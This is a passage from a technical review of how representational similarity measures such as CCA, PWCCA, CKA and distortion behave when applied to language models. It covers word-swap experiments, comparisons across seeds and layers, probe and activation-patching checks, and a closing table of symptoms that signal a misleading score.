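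The researchers calculated how often each neuron or feature was active on text in each language, and selected those that favoured one language or a few. They repeated the selection after shuffling the words within every sentence. They compared the two selections by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons or features in both selections divided by the number in either.

Neuron overlap was moderate to high in all the languages tested. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, it often exceeded 0.7. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.7 share about 82% of their members. Several languages written in the Latin alphabet had somewhat lower overlap among the sparse features. Verma and colleagues report that the robustness to shuffling also held in Llama-3-8B and in two Gemma 2 models, the larger with nine billion parameters.

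The measure does respond to some changes. When the researchers transcribed non-Latin text into the Latin alphabet, the overlap with the units for the original script was typically below 0.3. The shuffling result is therefore informative about language identity, which these units seem to track through words and script more than word order.

Whether a neuron stays in the language-specific set after shuffling is much less informative about sentence structure. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi words and 1% of words in other languages. After shuffling, it might respond to different Hindi words, or respond twice as strongly, and still be active on 40% of them. It would stay in the set, even though the measured distortion would be large.

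The selection rules also excluded many features that might respond to grammar. A sparse feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of the tokens, so a feature that responds only to an uncommon construction would not qualify.

### Why these results do not contradict the BERT results

Alleman and colleagues asked whether swaps that break phrases change representations more than similar swaps that keep phrases whole. Chan and colleagues compared shuffling with other kinds of damage, such as typos, but had no control that kept phrases whole. Shuffling can leave representations closer to the originals than typos do, even though shuffles that break phrases change them more than shuffles that keep phrases whole.

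CKA would also make an effect as small as BERT's hard to see. Suppose two swaps cause distortions of 0.300 and 0.342, a difference equal to the coefficient for BERT's last layer. If the swaps do not change the vectors' lengths, the corresponding cosines are 0.955 and 0.942. CKA compresses small changes in a similar way, so the difference would be almost invisible on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

The scores also depend on how words are matched. Distortion compares each word with itself, whereas Chan and colleagues probably matched tokens by position. Comparing a GPT-2 score from their study with a BERT score from Alleman and colleagues therefore cannot show which model is more sensitive to word order.

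Results for RoBERTa suggest that the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of model. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, the averaged vectors of both RoBERTa and GPT-2 changed less under shuffling than BERT's did. RoBERTa reads in both directions, so GPT-2's left-to-right design cannot be the only reason for its stability. Alleman and colleagues replicated the effect of swapping neighbouring words in other models, including RoBERTa. A raw cosine can miss changes because of averaging or a few dominant dimensions, whereas distortion standardizes the columns and compares the words one by one.

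### The gap for larger models

No published study appears to have compared phrase swaps with matched controls inside a left-to-right model. The closest evidence comes from Skrill and Norman-Haignere, who joined five 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters. In the later layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA, the influence of a replaced word dropped at the boundary between sentences, which the models must have detected from the words alone. But a sentence boundary is a much larger break than a phrase boundary, so the result does not show that these models respond to phrases as BERT does.

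Other studies of larger models measure different things. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) shuffles the tokens of long prompts in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, but it reports intrinsic dimension, which does not compare a word's representation before and after shuffling. Liu and Ding found in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers* that sentence boundaries strongly affect models' predictions. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tests a model with 32 billion parameters on shuffled reasoning text. The last two studies measure the models' outputs rather than their representations.

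Repeating the phrase swaps on a larger model would be straightforward with distortion, because it works on single sentences. CCA would need more data than it did for BERT. A layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 columns. Keeping them all with a chance level of 0.05 would take about 82,000 independent rows, or the words of at least 4,100 sentences of 20 words each.

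## Comparing layers, checkpoints and models

A word-swap experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the text. Many studies that apply CCA to language models instead run the same text through two layers, two checkpoints or two models. If each row represents a word, the rows match because the text is the same. But the columns of separate models do not correspond, so a direct distance between the two matrices means little.

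Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five image classifiers from different random starts, some on the true labels and others on shuffled labels that the networks could only memorize. Using PWCCA, they found that the later layers were more alike among networks trained on true labels than among those trained on shuffled ones, a difference that did not show up with cosine or Euclidean distance.

A score between two models also needs a reference, because even very similar training runs do not reach 1. The usual reference is a pair of runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. The similarity of such runs depends on the network's width and training. As Morcos and colleagues widened their classifiers, the CCA distance (1 minus the score) between runs with different seeds fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. In untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63.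 The reference runs should therefore match the models under study in both width and training.

### Part of speech before topic

Saphra and Lopez (2018) used such a reference in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* to study how a language model learns linguistic categories. Their model was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running summary (the hidden state) from each word to the next. They trained it on 227 million words of English Wikipedia for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

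Saphra and Lopez also trained several taggers, smaller LSTMs that predicted the next word's tag instead of the next word. Depending on the tagger, the tag was a part of speech, a semantic category, or a topic, defined as the Wikipedia article the word came from. After each epoch, they used SVCCA to compare the language model's layers with those of the finished taggers on 191,000 words of text.

Two language models with different starting weights had a similarity score of only about 0.64, which was the practical ceiling. To find a floor, the researchers trained taggers on shuffled tags. These taggers still scored above zero, probably because they were trained on the same kind of English sentences.

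In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for coarse parts of speech and least similar to the topic tagger, whose similarity score took the longest to stabilize. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns part of speech early and continues to learn about topic later.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for topic than for part of speech. Similarity to the topic tagger rose during training but stayed below the baseline set by shuffled topics. The topic tagger was also only 36% accurate when choosing among 100 topics, while the part-of-speech tagger was 50% accurate with 17 tags. A tagger that has learned little about topic is a poor standard for judging whether another model represents it.

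Saphra and Lopez also tried probes, whose accuracy hardly changed during training even though the language model was improving. They conclude that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. But the information the probes needed may have been available from the first epoch, and later training may only have reorganized it.

### Which layers settle first

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare each layer of an LSTM during training with the same layer at the end of training. In language models trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, the lower layers approached their final state before the higher ones. Cosine and Euclidean distance showed the same order, but with more noise. These distances work better here than between separate models because all the checkpoints come from one run.

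Saphra and Lopez found a slightly different order, with the first recurrent layer settling just after the second. They suggest this is because their training set was much larger, so their model had already seen a lot of text by the end of the first epoch. The choice of summary measure may also have contributed. Saphra and Lopez used SVCCA, whereas Morcos and colleagues weighted the correlations and found that removing the weights noticeably changed the result for a deeper LSTM.

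#### From one word to the next

In a preliminary experiment, Morcos and colleagues examined how the hidden state changes as an LSTM reads. They divided the hidden states for a long text among 20 matrices, so that the first held the states at words 1, 21, 41 and so on, the second those at words 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the last those at words 20, 40, 60 and so on. They then compared each matrix with the last one. Even with CCA, they found little similarity except for matrices close to the last. They conclude that the hidden state varies from word to word in a way that no linear map can undo.

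The low scores alone do not establish nonlinearity. A purely linear network could also get low scores, because each row pairs the states at two different words, and every word read in between adds information that the earlier state did not contain.

A follow-up experiment removed the new information by giving the network the same input 20 times in a row. The CCA similarity between states was high when the repetition began early in the text and much lower when it began late. This is better evidence of nonlinear change, and it suggests that the amount of change depends on the text the network has already processed.

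### Training objective and random seed

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used PWCCA to compare transformers trained to translate a sentence, predict the next word, or fill in hidden words as BERT does. The models all had six layers of 512 columns and the same data, design and starting weights. With more than 100,000 tokens as rows, the mean squared correlation expected by chance was only about 0.005.

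Models trained on different objectives were much further apart than models trained on the same objective with different seeds. Voita calls this a "sanity check" on PWCCA in *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. If changing the seed had made as much difference as changing the objective, the scores would have been of little use for measuring the objective's effect. The translation and hidden-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model, which cannot use the words to the right of the current one.

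Voita and colleagues also measured the distance between neighbouring layers. It shrank steadily from bottom to top in the translation model, but not in the other two models. They attribute this difference to a change of task partway up those two models. A next-word model has to replace information about the current word with a prediction of the next. The hidden-word model first mixes in context, losing some information about the word's identity, and then recovers it near the top.

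Another of their experiments resembles a word swap. At one layer, they stopped all other tokens from attending to a chosen token, then used PWCCA to compare the other tokens' vectors with and without the block. Rare tokens generally influenced the others more than frequent tokens did, so a swap and its control should involve words of similar frequency. However, the extreme influence of rare tokens in some layers disappeared when the researchers trained models on text with 10% of the tokens replaced at random.

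A direct distance would also have been possible here, and would have included any shift shared by all the affected tokens, which PWCCA misses.

Voita and colleagues also tested how far grammar determines which vectors are close together. For many occurrences of a word, they checked whether the nearest vectors had the same supertag, a detailed label for how a word combines with the words around it. In the hidden-word model, the nearest vectors shared a supertag less often in the upper layers. Alleman and colleagues found that phrase boundaries still had a reliable effect in BERT's last layer. The two findings are compatible because breaking a phrase can change a word's vector even if grammar does not determine which other vectors are closest to it.

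### Families of models

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and the earlier recurrent model ELMo. They ran sentences from the Penn Treebank through each model and represented each word by the vector of its last token. Their similarity measures included SVCCA, PWCCA, CKA and one that matched every neuron with its most correlated neuron in another layer and averaged these correlations.

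Comparing individual neurons showed that layers of the same model resembled each other, but layers of different models had little in common. CKA showed fairly strong similarity between different models too, and SVCCA and PWCCA showed somewhat less. The models therefore share information but distribute it differently among their neurons. Lower layers were more alike across models than higher layers, perhaps because they are closer to the input text, which is the same for every model.

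Models from the same family were most alike. A version of ELMo built from transformer layers was closer to the other ELMo models and GPT than to BERT or XLNet. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training objective matters considerably. They acknowledge that models in a family also share training data, which could explain some of the similarity.

Two GPT-2 models or two XLNet models were more alike than a GPT-2 and an XLNet even with random weights, so training can't be the cause. One possible cause is that models in the same family split words into the same tokens, and an untrained network may do little more than pass token identity to higher layers. Comparing untrained copies would show how much of the similarity within a family exists before training.

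The same study compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, and found that the top layers changed most. In a related test, the researchers froze some of BERT's layers during fine-tuning. Across four tasks, freezing the bottom six layers, which normally changed least, gave accuracy 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points higher than freezing the top six.

### Similarity between models that interact

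*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the similarity of two models' representations predicts how the models behave together. The study covers 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself.

The similarity score for two models is the average linear CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, computed on the last-token vectors from 1,000 WikiText passages. Scores ranged from 0.106 for two sizes of Gemma 3 to 0.92 for Phi-4 paired with itself. A model scores below 1 with itself because the average includes comparisons between its different layers.

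Each pair then played four games that reward cooperation or anticipating the partner. The table gives the estimated improvement in the result as CKA rises from 0 to 1. The last column gives the smallest estimate across the four collections of text used to compute CKA, two of which are mathematical.

| Game | What the players do | CKA from WikiText | Smallest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | Guess the partner's secret word from a one-word hint | 88.2% | 58.0% |
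| Public good | Pay into a shared pot that grows by 30% and is split equally | 34.8% | 29.8% |
| Divide a dollar | Demand a share, and get nothing if the demands exceed $1 | 29.9% | 13.7% |
| Beauty contest | Name a number close to two-thirds of the average | 4.5% | 3.4% |

The estimates come from a regression with a separate term for each model. If a model contributes a lot regardless of which model it is paired with, that term absorbs most of the effect, so the slope for CKA reflects the particular pairing.

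Pairs of similar models also produced less varied text in creative tasks. The two models in a pair brainstormed together, then each wrote its own text, and a classifier sorted ten outputs into groups with distinct content. For haiku, a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 corresponded to about 3.4 fewer groups. Text quality showed no clear trend with CKA.

The percentages in the table overstate the differences between actual pairs, because no pair had a CKA of 0 or 1. Word guessing improved by about 66% over the observed range. The top of that range is a model paired with itself.

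Potter and colleagues also controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor of cooperation, but moving from the least to the most similar pair improved the standardized result by only 0.06 standard deviations. If the researchers standardized each game separately, the effect is small. In the beauty contest, similarity was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included the gap between the players' numbers.

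Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the trends were consistent with debiased CKA. A more serious limit is that nobody varied similarity experimentally. Models trained on overlapping data may have similar representations and similar habits in games. Potter and colleagues suggest that CKA may be a useful indicator of such hidden factors.

The association was strongest in the first third of the layers, which the paper interprets as a sign that shared word meanings matter most. The use of CKA could also contribute to this pattern, because a few strong dimensions often dominate CKA in later layers and may hide differences that affect behaviour.

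### Yardsticks for a word swap

Similarity between seeds or layers can serve as a yardstick for the effect of a word swap. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer of BERT has these mean squared CCA scores on the same sentences:

| Comparison with the original activations | Score | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer after a phrase swap | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Same layer after the control swap | 0.88 | 0.12 |
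| Next layer, original text | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Same layer, different seed | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The phrase swap lowers the score 30% as much as a change of seed does, and the control lowers it 40% as much. Each lowers it about as much as one layer of processing does. All four comparisons must use the same measure, number of rows and number of components, or differences in the chance level will distort the ratios. Small changes in the representations barely lower a score near 1, so a drop 30% as large corresponds to a change in the representations about 55% as large (√0.30 ≈ 0.55).

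Using the distance between neighbouring layers as the yardstick requires no second model. This distance can also be measured directly, though roughly, because each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the columns of neighbouring layers partly correspond. But Voita and colleagues found that the distance varies with depth. A swap could therefore seem to have more effect in some layers only because those layers normally change the activations less, so the unscaled scores should appear next to the ratios.

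Comparing a change with the difference between seeds shows how large the change is, but not how important it is. Two seeds can have quite different activations and still perform equally well, because each network's later layers have adapted to its earlier ones. The later layers cannot adapt to a word swap, so a swap can lower the score less than a change of seed does and still affect the output more.

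Researchers have published sets of BERT models that differ only in seed, so an experimenter can also test whether a result holds across training runs by repeating the swap and its control in several of these models. Adding more sentences to an experiment on one model cannot test this. If neither swap had a systematically larger effect, the probability that the control would cause more distortion in all five of a set of five models would be 1/32, or about 3%.

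## Checking a similarity score against what the model does

Comparing a similarity score with the differences between seeds or layers helps show how large it is, but not whether it tracks anything that affects the model's behaviour. Researchers have tested similarity measures on networks where they knew, or thought they knew, the right answer. An experimenter can also check a particular word-swap result using probes, the model's predictions, or interventions on its activations.

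### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing similarity measures on pairs of networks with the same design, trained from different random starts. For each layer of the first network, the measure should rate the layer at the same depth in the second as the most similar. They trained ten convolutional networks to classify small images and ten transformers to translate, then counted how often each measure identified the right layer. They ran the transformer test at four points within each sublayer.

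| Measure | Convolutional (%) | Transformer, after normalization (%) | After column rescaling (%) | After attention or feed-forward step (%) | Sublayer output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
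| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

The convolutional comparison covered nine layers, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. PWCCA did no better than that, and mean CCA did much worse, which means it consistently ranked the wrong layers higher. The transformer comparison covered 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time, and every measure did far better. Mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

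The paper is best known for showing that CKA can be used to identify matching layers and CCA cannot. This result holds for its convolutional networks but not for its transformers, which are much closer to the models in word-swap studies. Layer width may explain the difference, because CCA's chance level rises with width, and the transformer layers were all equally wide while the convolutional layers varied in width.

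The layer-matching test also doesn't show whether a measure can detect the effects of a word swap. A measure passes if its scores vary with depth but not with the random seed, and a word swap changes neither. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so a measure could match every layer without indicating how much two layers differ in function. It also assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job in every network. Kornblith and colleagues present the test as a sanity check and call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count.

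### Sensitivity to changes in function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, argue that a similarity measure should respond to changes that alter what a representation can be used for (sensitivity) and not respond to other changes (specificity). They tested PWCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, mainly on versions of BERT. They put the plain CCA results in an appendix because PWCCA did far better.

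They began with two informal tests. To test specificity, they compared the layers of BERT models that differed only in random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same model. Procrustes distance fell in between, since a difference in depth outweighed a difference in seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

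To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. The probe's accuracy was 80% with all the components, and guessing would give 50%. They counted the change as detectable once the measured distance between the altered layer and the original was greater than the distance between models trained from two different seeds.

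| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage because it gives so much weight to the strongest directions, as in the earlier example where a small feature was lost.

Ding and colleagues then made the tests systematic. They collected representations that differed in some respect, such as seed or layer, and used the one with the highest accuracy on a task as the reference. They computed the distance and the difference in accuracy between the reference and each of the others. A good measure should give distances that have a high rank correlation with the differences in accuracy.

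| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Question-answering probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
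| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance came first in only one row but second in all the others. Ding and colleagues value this consistency, although Procrustes distance's average of 0.580 is only slightly above CKA's 0.557 and PWCCA's 0.544.

The fourth row is the most relevant to word order. Its test uses sentence pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the second contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. The 100 BERT models differed only in their fine-tuning seed and did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences, even though they were computed on ordinary sentences. Some of the variation between seeds that was treated as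 noise in the informal test therefore reflected real differences in behavior, so PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed is not purely a fault.

No measure did well in the last two rows, so a similarity score can miss behavioural differences altogether. The ranking of measures also depends on how researchers alter the network. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes another study, in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the change in function better than the CCA measures did in that study.

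All these tests vary the model and keep the text fixed, but the same procedure would work for word swaps. The experimenter would make many swaps, record how far each moves a layer's activations and how much it changes the model's output, and correlate the two.

### Changing CKA without changing function

CKA can also fall sharply when almost nothing has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the samples in a matrix stay in place and the rest all move the same distance in one direction. As that distance grows, the CKA between the original matrix and the altered copy approaches:

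CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/L² × √D

Here ρ is the share of samples that stay in place, and m is their mean. L² is the average squared length of all the centred samples, and D is the effective number of dimensions from the discussion of chance levels.

CKA centres the data, so moving one sample has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way. The formula therefore also covers a single outlier, with ρ = 1/n. With 8,000 words and 109 effective dimensions, as in earlier examples, moving one typical word far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001, even though the other 7,999 words have not moved.

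By a rough calculation, the word must move about 28 times the typical distance from the mean to bring CKA down to 0.7, but in a passage of 128 tokens, about 3.5 times is enough. Computing CKA one passage at a time, as Chan and colleagues probably did, is therefore much riskier than pooling the words of many sentences.

Such a movement need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, that layer's output stays the same. Two groups of samples can also move apart while the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margin. Davari and colleagues then developed an optimization procedure that makes CKA much higher or lower while the network's outputs hardly change. They could even use it to choose the CKA scores between several layers in advance.

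These constructed cases show that CKA can mislead, but they don't measure how often it does. Davari and colleagues also point to a natural example. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues found that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the later layers of large image networks. An extreme sample raises CKA if it is extreme in the same way in both matrices, and lowers it if it is extreme in only one. In a word-swap study, it is easy to recompute the score without the words that have the largest activations or the largest changes.

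### Similarity inherited from the input

A score can also be too high because both matrices come from similar inputs. Inputs that resemble each other tend to have similar representations in a network's early layers, whatever the network has learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a trained image network. They made two copies and added different random noise to every weight, which should have destroyed what the copies had learned. In the first layer, the two noisy copies had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the intact network and a version fine-tuned on similar images.

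Their correction removes from each table of similarities whatever the input similarities predict:

K′ = K − αK₀

K is the layer's table of dot products between samples, K₀ is the same table for the inputs, and α is the slope of a least-squares regression of K on K₀. CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues, so the method removes any created by subtracting αK₀ from K, then computes CKA as usual. As expected, the corrected score was higher for the related networks (0.72) than for the noisy copies (0.43).

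This demonstration used only 20 images, so the small sample may also have inflated the original scores. A larger test supports the correction. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on one image collection with 50 networks trained on another, and measured how often the similarity was clearly higher than between random networks. Averaged across the network's blocks, this happened 24% of the time with ordinary CKA and 50% with the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, the corrected version identified every related pair, while ordinary CKA identified none. Neither version identified any in the deepest four blocks.

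In a word-swap experiment, the two texts contain the same words, so the problem could be worse. Suppose word identity accounts for 80% of the squared entries in each centred table, and the remaining 20% depends on context and is unrelated to word identity. If the context parts have a similarity of 0.7 after a phrase swap and 0.5 after its control, then:

phrase swap: CKA = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

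control: CKA = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

The control still has the lower score, but the difference has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.04. Subtracting the word-identity part would restore the original difference, at least approximately.

Cui and colleagues designed the correction for two networks that receive the same input, but a swap changes the input. One solution is to build K₀ from the word embeddings before the model adds position information. K₀ is then the same for both versions of the text, if each word is matched to itself. The correction works only for CKA and RSA. For CCA, the experimenter could instead subtract each word's average vector over many other sentences, which leaves the part that depends on context. Distortion needs no such correction, because subtracting one of a word's two vectors from the other removes anything they share.

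### Probes trained on intact sentences

Alleman and colleagues checked distortion against three grammatical probes. One predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted the label, such as noun phrase or clause, of the word's grandparent in the parse tree. The third applied a linear map to the word vectors so that the squared distance between any two words matched their distance in the parse tree.

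They trained the probes on BERT's representations of intact sentences, then applied them, without retraining, to sentences in which two neighbouring words had changed places. They measured the damage as:

impairment = average of [ log p(correct label | original) − log p(correct label | swapped) ]

If the probability of a word's correct part of speech falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that word contributes log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. For the tree-distance probe, the probability is that of the true distance under a Poisson distribution centred on the predicted one. The test used 600 sentences, with one swap of each type per sentence.

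For part of speech, impairment rose only slightly with distortion, which is unsurprising because a word and its neighbours usually indicate its part of speech. For grandparent labels, impairment rose consistently with distortion, but only for swaps that broke a phrase boundary. For tree distance, impairment rose with distortion for every type of swap, and more steeply the further apart the two words were in the tree. Distortion in BERT therefore seems to reflect changes in information about sentence structure more than about word classes.

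However, each point in the comparison is an average for one layer and one type of swap, so the trends run across layers. Distortion grows with depth, and impairment may also grow with depth for unrelated reasons. A stronger test would compare sentences within one layer to see whether those with the most distortion also have the most impairment.

A rise in impairment also does not prove that the information is gone. The probes were trained only on vectors from intact sentences, so they would fail even if the swap had only moved grammatical information to other directions. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can train a second probe on swapped sentences and test it on other swapped sentences. If its accuracy returns to the original level, the information is still there in a different form. The original labels may also be wrong for the swapped sentence. If the swap produces another grammatical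 sentence, a model that represents the new structure correctly will score badly against the old tree.

### Prediction loss and generated text

A probe shows what an outside classifier can read from a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. Chan and colleagues measured the model's own output in two ways. Output divergence is the edit distance between the texts generated from the clean and perturbed inputs, divided by the length of the longer text. Prediction loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2.

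| Perturbation | Output divergence at 30% | Prediction loss at 30% | Prediction loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Character substitution | 0.883 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random token | 0.577 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random word | 0.569 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonym | 0.421 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffling | 0.387 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

Character substitution changed the generated text most, and shuffling changed it least. Random tokens raised the prediction loss most, and synonyms had the smallest effect on it. The CKA scores reported earlier agreed better with the changes in generated text than with those in prediction loss. But this is weak evidence that CKA tracks the output, because mismatched tokens also lowered the scores for typos and altered characters.

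Output divergence and prediction loss can move in opposite directions. When the strength of character substitution rose from 30% to 50%, output divergence rose from 0.883 to 0.932, but prediction loss fell from 7.21 to 6.73. Badly corrupted text probably splits into many short tokens, and these may be easier to predict than whole words.

Another problem is that the prediction loss is summed over the whole sequence, apparently including the replacement tokens. A random token is hard to predict however well the model handles the perturbation, so some of the increase in loss comes from the replacements themselves. In a word-swap study, measuring the loss only on words that have not moved is better. For GPT-2, these words should come after the swap. For BERT, the experimenter can mask one unmoved word at a time and record the probability of the correct word.

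The comparison between adversarial and random substitutions in the same positions is more convincing. At 30% strength, adversarial tokens gave the smallest GPT-2 a prediction loss of 11.03 and an output divergence of 0.64, compared with 8.52 and 0.57 for random tokens. They also lowered CKA more. The researchers chose the adversarial tokens to raise the loss, so the higher loss was expected, but the procedure did not directly favour lower CKA or higher output divergence. Adversarial tokens produced higher loss and output divergence than random tokens in all six models.

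### Putting the original activations back

Activation patching tests more directly whether a change inside the model affects its output. The experimenter runs the model on the perturbed text, replaces some of its activations with those from the clean text, and measures how far the output returns to what it was for the clean text. Chan and colleagues did this for each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. A recovery of 100% would mean that patching a single head had fully restored the clean output.

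Recovery was greater for heads that tend to copy, meaning that they make the model more likely to produce the tokens they attend to. After accounting for each head's layer and the size of its weights, the rank correlation between copying and recovery of the prediction loss was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. For output divergence, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.44.

Chan and colleagues caution that these correlations do not show that copying causes the recovery, since copying heads may have more influence on the output in general. Patching needs matching positions, so they could test only the two perturbations that keep the number of tokens the same. A shuffled position holds a different word, so patching it inserts another word's clean activation and does not just restore the old context. They do not report whether patching helps more in layers with lower CKA, so the experiment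 provides no direct evidence that their similarity scores matter to the output.

For a word swap, a more useful version would restore only the words that did not move, one layer at a time, because restoring every position would reproduce the original output. If restoring the unmoved words in a layer barely changes the model's predictions, their distortion in that layer has little effect on what the model does. The experimenter can then compare how much the predictions recover after the phrase swap and after its control.

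### Similar representations, different predictions

The same change in similarity can accompany different changes in output, because the last step of a model may amplify a small difference or remove a large one. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared pairs of image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes to their input. By global measures such as CKA and Procrustes similarity, the two models' representations were more alike for images on which the models disagreed than for images on which they agreed.

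Only a local measure, based on shared nearest neighbours, gave slightly lower similarity for images on which the models disagreed. These were different images from those on which the models agreed, so the choice of images may have affected the scores. But Klabunde and colleagues traced the differing predictions to the final classification layer, and retraining only that layer made the models' predictions more alike.

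A word-swap experiment uses one model, so a difference between two classification layers cannot cause this problem. A similar problem can still occur when two words are almost equally likely to come next, because a tiny change in the activations may then reverse their order. Comparing the full set of predicted probabilities is therefore a better check than comparing only the most likely word.

Model stitching also relates representations to function. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA is harder to interpret than such a functional score because CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

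An experimenter could use the same idea to check a high CCA score after a word swap. They would fit a linear map from the swapped activations back to the originals on half of the sentences, then run the model's remaining layers on the mapped activations from the other half. If this nearly restores the original output, the map has recovered the information the model needs. If the output was also far from the original without the map, the model could not use that information in its altered form, despite the high CCA score.

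### Symptoms of a misleading score

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CCA is close to 1 for every perturbation, even a full shuffle | Too few rows for the number of columns | Exchange whole sentences in one matrix, or fit CCA on half the sentences and score the rest |
| CKA is high for both the swap and its control, with little difference between them | Both texts contain the same words | Regress out the similarity of the word embeddings |
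| An untrained copy of the model shows the same difference between swap and control | The architecture or the design of the swaps | Match the swaps for distance moved and position in the sentence |
| CKA drops sharply although most words have barely moved | A few extreme words | Remove the words that moved most and recompute |
| CKA stays near 1 although distortion is large | A few strong columns dominate, or all the words moved in the same way | Standardize the columns, and compare Procrustes distance with plain distance |
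| CCA drops although distortion is small | Noise in weak directions | Keep fewer components, or use R² |
| The swap and its control change places when the number of components changes | The reduction keeps different directions in each matrix | Repeat with several thresholds and compare distortion |
| Typos lower the score far more than shuffles do | Extra tokens put the rows out of step | Use one row per word and check that the words match |
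| In a left-to-right model, late swaps seem harmless | Words before the swap cannot change | Drop the rows before the first moved word |
| A probe fails after the swap although CCA is high | The information has moved to other directions | Train a new probe on swapped sentences |
| Distortion is large but the output hardly changes | Later layers make little use of what changed | Restore the unmoved words' activations and measure the recovery |
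| The output changes but the score does not | The change lies in weak directions, or two predictions were nearly tied | Inspect all the canonical correlations and compare the predicted probabilities |
| Only one of many layers shows a difference | A chance result from searching the layers | Repeat the whole search with swap and control labels exchanged at random |
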